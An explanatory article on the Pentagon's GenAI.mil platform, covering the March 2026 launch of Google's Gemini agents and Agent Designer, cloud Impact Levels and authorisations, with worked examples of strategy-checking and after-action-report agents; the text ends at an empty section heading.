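# Google's Gemini agents at the Pentagon: the March 2026 rollout and what followed

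## The Pentagon's AI platform before the agents

GenAI.mil is a website where US Department of Defense staff use commercial artificial intelligence. It opened on 9 December 2025 with one product, Gemini for Government, the version of the Gemini models and tools that Google sells to public bodies. On 10 March 2026 Google added AI agents and a tool for building more, and offered both to the department's roughly three million civilian and military staff. The department, commonly called the Pentagon, has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

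An agent can carry out a multi-step task from a single instruction, whereas a chatbot's user has to direct each step. Suppose a contracting officer has to check a draft statement of work (the document that sets out what a supplier must deliver) against a policy handbook. With a chatbot, she pastes in the draft and asks for its key terms. She reads the answer, looks up the rules that seem to apply, pastes those in, asks for a comparison and copies the result into a checklist. An agent finds the terms, searches the handbook, compares the two and fills in the checklist itself. This saves her an afternoon, but she no longer sees the intermediate results, so if the agent misreads a term at the start, the error can run through the whole document without her noticing.

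### Networks, Impact Levels and authorisations

The Pentagon keeps data on separate networks according to its classification. Everyday email, file transfer and web browsing run on NIPRNet, the unclassified network, which has a protected connection to the public internet. SIPRNet carries information classified up to secret. JWICS carries top secret material and is used mainly for intelligence work. A planner therefore can't use a chatbot on NIPRNet to work with documents stored on SIPRNet unless the Pentagon installs and approves a separate copy there.

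Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is not secret, but law or policy requires the government to protect it. The official registry sorts CUI into more than 20 category groups, according to Microsoft's *DoD IL5 overview*.

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which sets the Pentagon's cloud security rules, also uses a scale of Impact Levels (ILs) for Pentagon data hosted in a commercial company's cloud. Each level combines the sensitivity of the information with the damage that would follow if someone leaked it, altered it or cut off access to it. *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* (Rice, 2018) explains that the numbering has gaps because DISA folded levels 1 and 3 of an older six-level model into the levels above them without renumbering the rest.

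| Impact Level | What it covers | How users connect |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public or non-critical unclassified information | Public internet |
| IL4 | CUI | NIPRNet |
| IL5 | More sensitive CUI and unclassified national security systems | NIPRNet |
| IL6 | Classified information up to secret | SIPRNet |

IL5 is the most important level for GenAI.mil. At this level, the provider must keep its equipment physically separate from non-federal customers' systems, and the contract must bar foreign persons from accessing the data.

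News reports from 2026 also mention an IL7, which is not on the published scale. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) leaves everything above secret to other policies. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified* (2026) calls IL7 "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems". Martin's *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (2026) says instead that IL6 and IL7 networks both handle information only up to secret. Breaking Defense's reading is more likely, since IL6 already reaches secret and a higher level with the same ceiling would have no obvious purpose.

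A commercial cloud product needs two approvals before Pentagon staff can work with it. DISA first examines the company's service and grants a provisional authorisation at a given Impact Level. Google's cloud has one at IL5, according to Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*. The Pentagon official responsible for the application must then issue an authorisation to operate, which NIST, the US standards agency, defines as a senior official's decision to let a system run and "to explicitly accept the risk". That risk mostly concerns the protection of data and networks, so a fully approved chatbot can still give wrong answers.

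### Who is in charge

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the department's chief technology officer, runs the Pentagon's AI effort. He oversees the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), now led by Cameron Stanley. The War Department's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem* announced Stanley's appointment. The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, a unit within Michael's organisation, was the team behind GenAI.mil.

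Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, created CDAO in December 2021 and had it report directly to her. On 14 August 2025 the current deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, placed it under Michael. CDAO (2025) presented the change as a way to speed up the use of AI across the department, but the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) described it as "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led CDAO's predecessor, thought the force would take it to mean that AI "isn't a priority". The Defense Innovation Unit, another Pentagon technology office, had also once reported to the same under secretary, and senior officials reportedly felt that this weakened it. Congress later gave its director a direct line to the secretary.

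The fear looks misplaced, at least for GenAI.mil. The platform opened less than four months after the move, and the defense secretary personally promoted it. Staffing was a more immediate problem. CDAO had lost many of its senior leaders and technical employees during the Trump administration's cuts to the federal workforce. Michael told Vincent (2025), in *An early look at the Pentagon's plan to deliver AI at scale*, that he was having to "rebuild talent". He had set aside time on what he called "recruiting Tuesdays" to email, call and interview candidates.

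### NIPRGPT and the other in-house tools

Military staff had chatbots well before December 2025. The Pentagon set up Task Force Lima in August 2023 to study the uses and dangers of generative AI. Meanwhile, the armed services separately adopted tools such as CamoGPT and Ask Sage. Some of these could do things that GenAI.mil at first could not. CamoGPT, for instance, can process secret information on SIPRNet, though it cannot search the web, according to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier for the Dept*.

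NIPRGPT was especially widely used. The Air Force Research Laboratory released it in June 2024 for the unclassified network it was named after. In the laboratory's launch statement, *Department of the Air Force launches NIPRGPT*, officials called it an "experimental bridge" that would let staff practise while commercial products went through security review, and suggested using it for correspondence, background papers and code. Air Force leaders also wanted troops to have an approved tool so that they would not type sensitive material into public ones. More than 80,000 members of the Air Force and Space Force tried it within three months, and about 700,000 people across the Pentagon had used it by the time it shut down, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. The Air Force never disclosed which models it had customised, but they reportedly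 included Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. If so, the later change to GenAI.mil had less to do with the underlying models than with who packaged and ran them.

NIPRGPT also shows what an authorisation allows. According to the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025), the system was authorised to operate at IL5, and staff could enter CUI. They could not enter classified or export-controlled material, personally identifiable information or protected health information. They could not expect privacy, because the government reserved the right to monitor and search whatever they typed. The Air Force warned that the model could produce false answers and that users were responsible for checking them. It also warned that an AI system can combine many harmless items into something more sensitive than any one of them.

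The Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks in April 2025, citing cybersecurity and data governance concerns. Some AI companies also objected, arguing that the Air Force was wasting time and money building what it could buy.

The Air Force had planned to retire NIPRGPT in 2026, but in December 2025 its data and AI office told staff that the system would close on the 31st, when the current contract ran out. The office gave them about three weeks to move to GenAI.mil or another approved tool. DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* reports that chat histories would become unavailable, uploaded files would not transfer automatically, and the Air Force had supplied no tool for exporting them. The office conceded that GenAI.mil "may not meet every specific need", and a defense official told DefenseScoop that people were "furious" to be getting less capability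 than NIPRGPT had offered.

The Air Force closed NIPRGPT when the contract was ending and the Pentagon had a commercial platform for everyone. Lack of users was not the reason, and nothing in the Air Force's public explanation points to a security failure. Troy Meink, the Air Force secretary, later wrote of "phasing out legacy AI systems" and "simplifying our capabilities" in a post that ExecutiveGov quoted.

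### The launch of GenAI.mil

Michael announced GenAI.mil at a conference on 9 December 2025. He said that three million employees, troops and contractors would have AI on their desktops by the end of the week, and that the department had had "very little to show" in the field over the previous five years, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025). Google was one of four companies that had signed AI contracts with the Pentagon that summer, and products from the other three were to follow.

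He gave three purposes for the effort. The first was what he called enterprise use, meaning the efficiency gains any large organisation might seek. The second was intelligence, where satellites and other sources collect far more than analysts examine. The third was warfighting, in which he included logistics, planning, modelling and simulation.

Gemini for Government was suited mainly to office work. It ran at IL5, on the unclassified network, and nearly all the examples Google Cloud (2025) gave were administrative, such as summarising policy handbooks, drawing up compliance checklists and onboarding new staff. The example closest to military operations was drafting risk assessments for operational planning. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, pitched it as a tool for warfare. "The future of American warfare is here, and it's spelled AI," he said in a video, adding that the software would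 help the military analyse video and imagery quickly, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Picks Google AI Platform for Its Millions of Employees* (2025).

Many staff first met the platform as a pop-up on their screens, with a line about victory and innovation, a link, and the words "I want YOU to use AI". Some took it for a test of their cybersecurity habits, Lopez (2025) wrote for the Pentagon's own news service in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*. A senior Army official told DefenseScoop that his office had wondered whether an adversary had hacked its computers (*The era of GenAI.mil is here*, 2025). Posters of Hegseth pointing like Uncle Sam, and an email from him, confirmed that the message was real. He expected everyone to "log in, learn it and incorporate it into your workflows immediately". He also told them to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use", as Alleyne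 (2025) noted in *Pentagon Deploys Google's Gemini AI to 3 Million Workers*.

Staff had less guidance on how to use it. The War Department (2025) had promised free training in its launch release, and Lopez pointed readers to an online course the next day. Yet more than a week after the launch, people who spoke to DefenseScoop knew of no formal training or full guide, only a ban on uploading personal data. They may not have found the course, or may not have counted it. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force said that the tool had "literally been shoved into our face" and that he would not use it until someone told him which tasks it was for. Others worried about who could read their queries, and several still asked whether Google would train its models on them, although Google had ruled out using the data to train its public models.

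A more technical complaint concerned the accuracy of the answers. The Pentagon's release promoted the product's grounding, which means making a model answer from supplied documents or databases instead of from its training alone. The sources included Google Search, and the Pentagon claimed that the method "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations", or confident false statements. A defense official disagreed, telling DefenseScoop that earlier military tools had drawn on collections that users put together themselves, whereas Gemini for Government appeared to draw by default on stored web pages, which the official thought "catastrophic for accuracy". Users could switch this off, but a beginner would not know to look for the setting. Google confirmed that the product retrieves material before answering and pointed to a document on how it curates the index, but did not reply to the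 detailed questions. The Pentagon and the official could both be partly right, because web pages can keep a model from inventing things and still be the wrong source for a military order.

Another senior Army official praised Gemini as "one of the better, if not the best" of the models the military had received. These views come from a handful of people, most of them anonymous, in the system's first days, and they are weak evidence of what three million people came to think of it.

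### Adoption by the services

A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that by 2 February 2026 five of the six military services had made GenAI.mil their standard AI platform and more than a million people had used it (*5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil as their go-to*). The Navy made the platform mandatory for its users. The Marine Corps chose it to replace overlapping general-purpose tools, and allowed controlled unclassified information on it but no personal, health or classified data, according to MeriTalk's *Marine Corps Adopts GenAI.mil Platform*. The Air Force and Space Force were retiring their older systems, while the Army adopted GenAI.mil but kept some access to the models it already had. Because Hegseth had ordered the whole department onto the platform in December, the services' declarations are better evidence that they followed the order than that they were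 satisfied with the platform.

The Coast Guard, which is part of the Department of Homeland Security, was the exception. It was developing its own tool, Ask Hamilton, though its staff could reportedly access GenAI.mil too. The Pentagon continued to move its older tools to GenAI.mil. In June 2026, CDAO (2026) announced that GAMECHANGER, its search engine for policy documents, would move there.

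## The March 2026 launch and its eight ready-made agents

Three accounts of the new agents came out on Tuesday 10 March 2026: a Google blog post, a social media message from the Pentagon's technology office, and Bloomberg Law's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026), which drew on an interview with Emil Michael. Google and the technology office wrote mainly about a tool staff could use to build their own agents. Most public information about the ready-made agents comes from Bloomberg.

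Kelly (2026), Google's vice president for federal business, introduced Agent Designer in the company's post *Gemini for Government*. The tool builds an agent from a description in ordinary language, and he said it would automate "repetitive, multi-step administrative tasks". In his examples, an agent could draft background notes for a meeting, list the action items from a team call, write a colleague's award nomination, or break a large project into a checklist with dates. Kelly described all of this as unclassified work and did not mention the ready-made agents or any plan for classified networks.

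The technology office's message, the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, was also about building agents, but its examples were closer to military work. Operators could generate after-action reports, which record what went well and badly in an exercise or operation. Analysts could turn images containing controlled unclassified information into memos, and comptrollers, who manage budgets, could build apps to analyse financial data. Staff could share an agent with their team immediately after building it. The office said "several pre-built agents" were already available, but did not name them or say how many there were.

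DefenseScoop's *Pentagon says employees can create their own 'custom AI assistants'* covered the message the same day but gave no further details of the ready-made agents. It noted that the Pentagon had not said whether Agent Designer would work with the OpenAI and xAI products due to join GenAI.mil. The Pentagon had also expected to add Anthropic's models but had since cut ties with the company, which had sued the day before the launch.

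Michael told Bloomberg Law that the agents would start on unclassified networks and that he was talking to Google about classified ones. Bloomberg also reported eight ready-made agents and described what some of them did.

### Three million people with access

All three accounts cited three million, which is roughly how many people the Pentagon offered the agents to, not how many used them. The number is also imprecise as a count of the workforce, since Kelly applied it to civilian and military personnel, while Michael had included contractors when he gave the same figure in December.

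Users of GenAI.mil need a common access card (the Pentagon's standard identity card) and a connection to the unclassified network, according to Joint Base San Antonio, a military installation in Texas. Six weeks after the launch, about 1.2 million people had used the platform, with or without agents, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). Jacob Glassman, a senior official in Michael's organisation, told the outlet that he did not expect everyone to use it, since the department employs "a lot of mechanics".

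### What is public about the eight

Bloomberg reported three functions: summarising meeting notes, building budgets, and checking proposed actions against the National Defense Strategy, the defense secretary's statement of the military's priorities. If each function belongs to a separate agent, five agents remain unidentified. Neither Google nor the Pentagon appears to have published a full list.

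The technology office offered the after-action reports and image memos in the Pentagon's message as examples of what staff could build for themselves, so they are probably not among the eight. Some of the ready-made agents Google supplies to commercial customers may be, though neither organisation has said so. Data Insights answers questions about a company's databases for people who can't write database queries, NotebookLM Enterprise summarises long documents, and Gemini Code Assist helps programmers. The strategy checker was presumably made for the Pentagon, as few other customers would want one.

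The missing list matters because a ready-made agent can reach far more people than most custom ones. If a clerk builds a faulty agent for her own office, perhaps a dozen colleagues will use it, while a fault in one of the eight could affect anyone on the platform. Without a list, outsiders can't tell which documents and databases these agents read, or whether any can do more than write a draft.

The three known functions also differ in how easily a user can spot a mistake. Someone who attended a meeting can read a summary of it and notice that a decision is missing. Mistakes in a budget are harder to spot, because the total can look plausible even when a cost has been left out, and the user has to go back to the original figures to find it. Mistakes in checking a proposal against a strategy are harder still, since competent readers may disagree about what the strategy requires.

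### Checking a proposal against the National Defense Strategy

Hegseth issued the current strategy on 23 January 2026 and told every part of the department to follow it, so staff need to compare their proposals with it. The unclassified text, the Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026), has four priorities, or "lines of effort": defending the US homeland, deterring China in the Indo-Pacific, getting allies to carry more of the burden, and rebuilding the American defense industry.

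Neither Google nor the Pentagon has explained how the agent makes its comparison, but the task suggests the main steps. Suppose an officer gives the agent a two-page proposal to send an American air-defense battery to Poland for two years while Polish crews learn to operate their own. The agent would pick out the location, forces, duration and purpose. It would then find the parts of the strategy that deal with Europe and with allies, compare them with the proposal, and write a short memo on where the two agree and where they conflict. Ideally, the memo would quote the passages it relies on so that the officer could read them herself.

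In this case the agent could find support for either answer. The strategy commits the Pentagon to "incentivize and enable" NATO allies to take primary responsibility for Europe's conventional defense, and training Polish crews would help with that. But the strategy also calls for "critical but more limited" American support in Europe and puts the homeland and China first. On that reading, sending another American battery to Poland would conflict with the strategy. The passages on Europe don't quantify "more limited", so the agent can't settle the question by counting batteries. A useful memo would explain both readings and leave the decision to the officer. If the agent only returned "aligned", she might never learn about the other reading.

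Some proposals concern subjects that the strategy barely touches, such as cognitive warfare, broadly the effort to influence how an opponent thinks and decides. The Cipher Brief's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy* found nothing in the text about doing more of it, but did find statements into which a reader could "read" a need for it. *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that the strategy discusses drugs and migration extensively but doesn't discuss using the military in cities. An agent checking a proposal in either area would have to treat the omission as permission, as a prohibition, or as no guidance, and the strategy's wording does not determine which is right.

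The agent also can't read everything the officer may have to comply with. The U.S. Code's *Secretary of Defense* section requires the secretary to present each strategy to Congress in classified and unclassified form, and the unclassified version must not be a summary of the classified one. An agent on the unclassified network can't access the classified version, and it can't safely infer the contents from a public text that isn't supposed to summarize them. A proposal could therefore match every relevant sentence of the public strategy and still conflict with the classified one.

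Both versions leave out much of the detail that planners need. The same law requires the secretary to issue separate guidance for contingency plans, including specific force levels and the resources likely to be available. The officer would need such information to find out whether the army has a battery to spare. GAMECHANGER's move to GenAI.mil may make more unclassified policy available for such checks, but it would not solve the problem of classified guidance.

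Even a perfect comparison would not establish that the deployment was lawful, that it would work, or that the officer had authority to order it. Staff might also reword a proposal until the agent produces a favourable memo. The strategy's broad language makes that fairly easy, since an author can describe almost any deployment abroad as deterring an enemy or helping an ally.

The agent could still save time by finding the relevant passages in seconds and catching a paper written around the previous strategy's priorities. These are good uses for a first check, as long as the people approving the proposal don't treat the result as a judgement on its merits.

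### Why the unclassified networks came first

Michael told Bloomberg Law that the Pentagon was starting with unclassified networks "because that's where most of the users are". Classified and top secret networks would come afterwards.

When he announced GenAI.mil in December, he said the department would later take the models to higher classification levels, DefenseScoop reported. In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) likewise promised to give staff leading models "at all classification levels". The March launch was therefore an early stage of a larger plan, and Google's description of the work as unclassified was accurate only for what it was releasing that day. Google later reached an agreement with the Pentagon for classified work.

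The unclassified network also had a practical advantage, because Gemini for Government was already running on it and a classified network would have needed a separate copy. The agents are authorised to operate at IL5, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks* (2026).

It is less clear whether this was also the cautious choice. A document that an agent leaks or mishandles on the unclassified network is likely to be less sensitive, but more people will encounter any fault there, and many of them will be using an agent for the first time. Michael's reason was about reaching the most staff quickly, so we can't tell from it how much the Pentagon expected to learn from unclassified use before moving to secret material.

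### Administrative work and military operations

Kelly wrote about using the agents for administrative tasks, but the Pentagon's technology office described broader uses. It wrote that Agent Designer would help with work "from logistics to strategy", and that automation would free "the warfighter" to deal with bigger problems.

The Pentagon's plans partly support Kelly's description, because they distinguish agents that help run a large organisation from agents that help fight a war. The Department of War's January AI strategy listed GenAI.mil as an "Enterprise" project, along with Enterprise Agents, which was meant to develop a method for building agents quickly and securely to transform office workflows. A separate project, Agent Network, was to develop agents for battle management and decision support.

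Military operations can depend on unclassified information being correct. An error in an unclassified spreadsheet of truck movements, for example, could leave a unit without enough fuel.

An unclassified agent can affect operations without controlling a weapon or using a secret network. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense in April that some of the most popular agents drafted after-action reports and "staff estimates", which are formal assessments of what an operation requires. It is unclear from the official's account whether these were among the eight ready-made agents. Drafting a staff estimate is paperwork, which fits Google's description, but commanders use the result to plan operations. The budget agent could also affect operations, though more slowly, by influencing what a unit can afford to buy or repair.

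An agent's mistake can change an operation even if nobody gave the agent an operational decision to make. For example, a logistics officer might ask an agent to estimate the fuel for a convoy of 40 trucks, each covering six miles per gallon, to travel to a site 300 miles away and back. If the agent found the correct distance and fuel consumption but calculated only the outward journey, it would report 2,000 gallons instead of 4,000. If the officer then copied that figure into the staff estimate and the commander approved the plan, the trucks would arrive with no fuel for the return.

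The Pentagon's safeguard against this is human review. The agents are supposed to produce drafts, which a person checks before submitting. In the convoy example, the officer would catch the error if she calculated the fuel herself or knew roughly how much the journey should take. If she only checked that the estimate was complete and well written, she would probably miss it, because 2,000 gallons is a reasonable amount of fuel for 40 trucks.

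## Agent Designer, the tool for building custom agents

Breaking Defense described using Agent Designer as vibe-coding, which means having an AI model write software from a plain-language description. The term is slightly misleading here because these agents consist mostly of written instructions and settings for a Gemini model, and builders can read and change both without knowing how to program.

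Google documents the tool as part of Gemini Enterprise, the commercial product behind Gemini for Government. The version on GenAI.mil seems to work much the same way, but its agents have had access to far less data.

### Describing the task

According to Google Cloud's instructions, a user can start by typing a description and having Gemini generate a first version of the agent, or by opening a visual editor and filling in every setting by hand. Many people will probably combine the two, since agents generated from a description can also be opened in the editor.

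Suppose a captain who runs training for a transport battalion has to write an after-action report on every exercise. In the latest exercise, a convoy opened a fuel point at 07:40 instead of 06:00 as planned. She wants an agent to draft the reports on this exercise and later ones.

Google Cloud advises builders to be specific about the output, to set limits on it, and to have Gemini ask about anything it needs to know. Following that advice, the captain might type:

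> Create an agent that drafts after-action reports on training exercises. Use the exercise plan, the observers' notes and the radio log that I upload. For each planned event, give what was supposed to happen, what happened, why, and what we should keep or change. Cite the document and page for every statement. Where two documents disagree, show both. Where the files don't cover something, write "no record". Keep the report under three pages. Before you start, ask me who will read it.

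She attaches the battalion's report template and two good reports from earlier exercises as reference material, then submits the request. Agent Designer drafts the agent and opens a screen with a chat on one side and the agent's design on the other. The design side has tabs for the agent's structure, its schedule and a live test.

She should read the drafted instructions closely, because Gemini fills in whatever her description left open. It might have expanded "why" into "identify who was responsible", which would turn a report meant for learning into one about blame. She can correct this by asking in the chat or editing the instructions herself. She can also add starter prompts, which are suggested opening questions for other users.

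### Subagents

A simple agent does the whole job itself. For longer jobs, a builder can add subagents, each with its own instructions, and have a main agent coordinate them. Google's tutorial *Create no code agents with Gemini Enterprise* starts with a one-paragraph request for an agent that plans supplies for a marathon. The builder then types "add sub-agents as needed" and may have to confirm the request before Gemini adds any.

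The captain could have one subagent build a timeline from the radio log and another sort the observers' comments by event. The main agent would compare both with the exercise plan and write the draft. If a time in the report is wrong, she can test the timeline subagent on its own. But the main agent may work only from what the subagents pass on, so a log entry that the timeline subagent drops as unimportant may never reach the draft.

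### Grounding an agent in documents

The model's training didn't cover the captain's exercise, so her agent needs grounding in her files, usually through retrieval. Software splits each document into short passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. When a user asks a question, the software converts it the same way and finds the passages whose numbers are closest. It gives the model those passages, the question and the agent's instructions, and the model uses the passages to write its answer. If the files are short, a system may skip the search and give the model the whole text.

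Retrieval can fail before the model writes anything. For example, if the radio operators called the fuel point "Amber" and never used the word "fuel", a search for why it opened late might miss the most useful log entries. The captain could fix this by adding the code name to the agent's instructions, but only if she realised that something was missing.

In *Demystifying GenAI.mil & WDP for Standards Research*, Olness (2026) told defense technical staff that retrieval restricts the AI to answers "exclusively from the text of your uploaded documents". This is too strong, because the model still composes its own sentences and can misread a passage or add something that no passage supports. Olness's advice to users is more cautious. It recommends checking the citations and searching the original document by hand for context the AI left out.

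### From preview to finished report

Before launching the agent, the captain can try it in the preview tab. A good test would be last year's exercise, for which she has a finished report to compare with the draft. When she is satisfied, she clicks "Create", and the agent is ready to use.

Before she uploads the plan, notes and log for the new exercise, she has to remove people's names, because the platform's rules bar personal data. Telling the agent to leave names out of the report wouldn't be enough, since she would already have uploaded them.

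The agent's draft might say that the fuel point opened 100 minutes late because the convoy left late, cite page 2 of the observers' notes, and recommend an earlier departure. The captain looks up page 2 and finds "convoy late", which seems to support the draft. But the observer was at the fuel point and saw only when the trucks arrived. The captain has to open the radio log as well to learn that the convoy left on time and then waited 85 minutes at a locked gate. The battalion needs to arrange for someone to open the gate, and the other 15 minutes still need explaining.

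Silas Schaeffer, a contractor at the Pentagon's Joint Personnel Recovery Agency, thought Agent Designer on GenAI.mil worked largely as "a customizable chatbot builder", as he wrote in *Improved but incomplete*, a spring 2026 opinion article in DefenseScoop. The platform's document generator failed regularly, often had trouble with tables, and couldn't produce spreadsheet files at all. The captain would probably have ended up pasting the text into her template.

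Scheduling worked better for him. He had an agent write a brief on personnel recovery news every morning, although the agent couldn't email it to him or his team. Scheduling suits after-action reports less well, since exercises don't finish at the same hour every week.

New agents are private to their builders. In the commercial product, administrators decide whether staff may share agents and whether each request to share needs approval, and they can suspend or hide agents, according to Google Cloud's guide to managing agents. Schaeffer had to add colleagues one at a time and had no link to send them, so they needed to know where to find the agent in the menu. This is inconvenient but probably limits how far a faulty agent spreads.

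His account covers only one user's experience with an early version, but it is still the most detailed public description of how the tool behaved on the Pentagon's network. It differs from that of Gavin Kliger, the Pentagon's chief data officer, who described a platform that "can run tasks on its own", according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026).

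### What Google lists as authorised for government use

A commercial customer can connect an agent to Gmail, Google Drive, Jira (a tool for tracking tasks) and many other services, but government customers have to consider which functions have passed a security review. Google publishes a list for IL4, the Pentagon level for controlled unclassified information, and for FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the security programme that civilian agencies use for cloud services.

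These are the main entries for building agents in the September 2026 version of Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government*:

| Feature | FedRAMP High | IL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uploading documents from a user's computer | Authorised | Authorised |
| Data held in Google's Cloud Storage and BigQuery | Authorised | Authorised |
| Web Grounding for Enterprise | Authorised | Authorised |
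| Letting users choose a model | Authorised | Authorised |
| Agent Designer and the gallery of agents | Authorised | DISA review |
| Deep Research agent | Authorised | DISA review |
| Image generation with Nano Banana | Authorised | DISA review |
| Live connections to Gmail, Google Drive and Google Calendar | Authorised | DISA review |
| Live connections to Microsoft Office 365 and Salesforce | Authorised | DISA review |
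| Grounding with ordinary Google Search or Google Maps | Switch off | Switch off |
| Personalisation and memory | Switch off | Switch off |

"DISA review" means that Google has submitted a feature and is waiting for DISA to approve it, according to Google Cloud's list of products in scope for government use. Model Armor, Google's filter for screening prompts and answers, is also under review, and the guidance includes instructions for IL4 customers to switch it off for their agents.

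Google distinguishes two kinds of connectors, which are software that links an agent to outside data. An ingestion connector copies the data into Google's cloud and indexes it there. A federated connector leaves the data where it is and searches it each time a user asks a question. Google allows some of its own ingestion connectors at IL5. The federated ones, which include connections to the Pentagon's edition of Office 365, were still waiting for IL5 authorisation in September.

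This fits what Schaeffer found. His agents could use public sources and uploaded files, but could not reach email or SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared documents. The captain could upload her radio log by hand, but her agent couldn't fetch it from the battalion's shared folder. Schaeffer also noticed that the platform kept no memory between chats and guessed that this might be for security. Google's instruction to switch memory off makes his guess plausible.

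### How the agents could have IL5 authorisation

Google's table has no IL5 column for Agent Designer. The feature was still waiting for approval at IL4, a lower level, more than six months after its launch on GenAI.mil. Yet a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense in April that the agents had an authorisation to operate at IL5, and Nextgov reported the same.

The April and July versions of Google's guidance used the label "Submitted", which the September version changed to "DISA review". By Google's definition, the two labels mean much the same thing, so the change doesn't show that the review had advanced.

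The official and Google were probably describing different decisions. Google's table shows DISA's provisional authorisations of suppliers' services, while the official was talking about the authorisation to operate the agents on the Pentagon's own platform.

Offering Agent Designer while DISA was still reviewing it seems to conflict with a Pentagon requirement. The owner of a Pentagon system must choose a cloud service that already has a provisional authorisation at the level of the data it will handle, according to STIG Viewer's copy of the requirement, *V-259883* (2024). An authorising official isn't supposed to make up for a missing one. But the requirement applies to the service, and Agent Designer is one feature of Gemini for Government, which Google Cloud (2025) advertised as having IL5 authorisation when GenAI.mil opened. The official responsible for GenAI.mil could have relied on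 that authorisation and accepted the risk of a feature still under review.

Google's guidance now leaves more room for such a decision. In November 2025, before GenAI.mil opened, Google Cloud told customers that they "must" switch off certain unauthorised features, and that using others would make their systems "no longer compliant". Agent Designer wasn't yet on the authorised list. By April 2026, Google Cloud was telling customers that they "may need to" switch features off, depending on their own assessment of the risk. For features that customers can't switch off, it recommended a risk assessment "prior to granting your authorization".

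Agent Designer wasn't the only feature that Pentagon staff were using while it was under review. Schaeffer was already using the image generator Nano Banana on GenAI.mil in the spring, and Google Cloud still listed it as only submitted at IL4 in July.

This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because neither the authorisation nor its conditions appear to be public. The official told Breaking Defense only that the authorisation rested on "clear operational boundaries" and didn't specify them. They might include a ban on live connections to other systems. Alternatively, DISA may have approved GenAI.mil's particular configuration separately, or Google's public table may be out of date. If the likely explanation is right, staff spent at least six months building agents for sensitive data with a feature whose review at a lower level wasn't finished.

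### Links to the Pentagon's own databases

The Pentagon promised in its launch message that custom agents could "ingest various data sources" but didn't name any. The clearest official announcement of a link to internal data came in June 2026, for GAMECHANGER, a policy search engine with more than 50,000 defense documents.

On 23 June, CDAO announced that the GAMECHANGER search application would move to GenAI.mil, where every employee could access it. In a revised release three days later, CDAO said instead that GenAI.mil was integrating GAMECHANGER's data into its AI platforms, "starting with Gemini Enterprise". The old application was closing that day. Users would first get a beta version of the search, with the full version expected later in the summer.

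CDAO didn't say whether staff could attach the collection to agents they had built. If they can, the captain's agent could check her report against the current rules on after-action reviews. If the collection works only through the platform's own search, she would still have to find and upload those rules herself.

Access to the War Data Platform, formerly called Advana, would be more useful. The platform brings together data from more than 400 of the department's business systems, according to CDAO's *Analytic Tools*. With that data, the captain's agent might compare the fuel the battalion planned to use with the fuel it drew, instead of relying on an observer's notes.

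Olness, who works in the Pentagon's standardization office, told technical staff in August that such access already existed: builders could connect custom agents directly to the platform and query live data, and an agent could see only what its user had permission to see. But his briefing is weak evidence. It mixes current functions with plans, and he labelled his main example, an agent for checking contractors' proposals, "visionary". The briefing also includes the prompt he used to start creating it with an AI tool, and its clearance for public release was still marked as pending. CDAO, which runs both systems, doesn't mention a live connection between agents and the War Data Platform in its GAMECHANGER releases. Some users may have one, but it would be unsafe to assume that agents on GenAI.mil generally do.

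### Workflow Builder and other later changes

Google renamed the commercial version of Agent Designer to Workflow Builder on 3 September 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise release notes*. Three weeks later, Google's guidance for government customers still used the old name.

The tool now makes two kinds of agent. Chat agents work much like those described above. Workflows, which Google had offered to selected customers since June, follow a sequence of steps the builder sets in advance. Google Cloud's *Workflow Builder overview* recommends them for processes that have a defined order or need a person's approval at some point.

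Google Cloud's *Workflows overview* says a workflow can start when a user asks for it, at a set time, or when data changes in a connected application. It can take different steps depending on conditions, and pause to ask a person for information or approval. The captain's workflow could start when an observer files new notes. It would check for a radio log, ask her for one if it was missing, write the draft, wait for her approval and email the report to her commander. That would remove two of Schaeffer's main complaints, that his agents could not fetch documents or deliver them.

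To let the agent email the report, she would have to let it read Outlook and make every kind of change that the Outlook connection supports. Builders can turn individual search functions on or off, but they can only allow or block adding and changing data for each connected application as a whole.

It is unclear how much of this has reached GenAI.mil. The most useful workflows depend on live connections to email and shared files, and those connections were still waiting for IL5 authorisation in September.

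Since 21 September, administrators of the commercial product have been able to transfer a shared agent to a new owner. This would matter to the armed forces if GenAI.mil adopted it, because officers change posts every few years. Administrators can't transfer a private agent, so an officer who never shares hers can't pass it to her successor this way. A transfer also switches off any schedule until the new owner turns it back on.

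The other change came on 1 June, when Google Cloud automatically switched many existing agents from the Gemini 3.1 Pro model to Gemini 3.5 Flash. Builders could choose a different model afterwards. An agent that did well in the captain's test in May could therefore have written a different report from the same files in June, and she would have had to repeat the test to find out whether it still did well.

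## How many people and agents are in use

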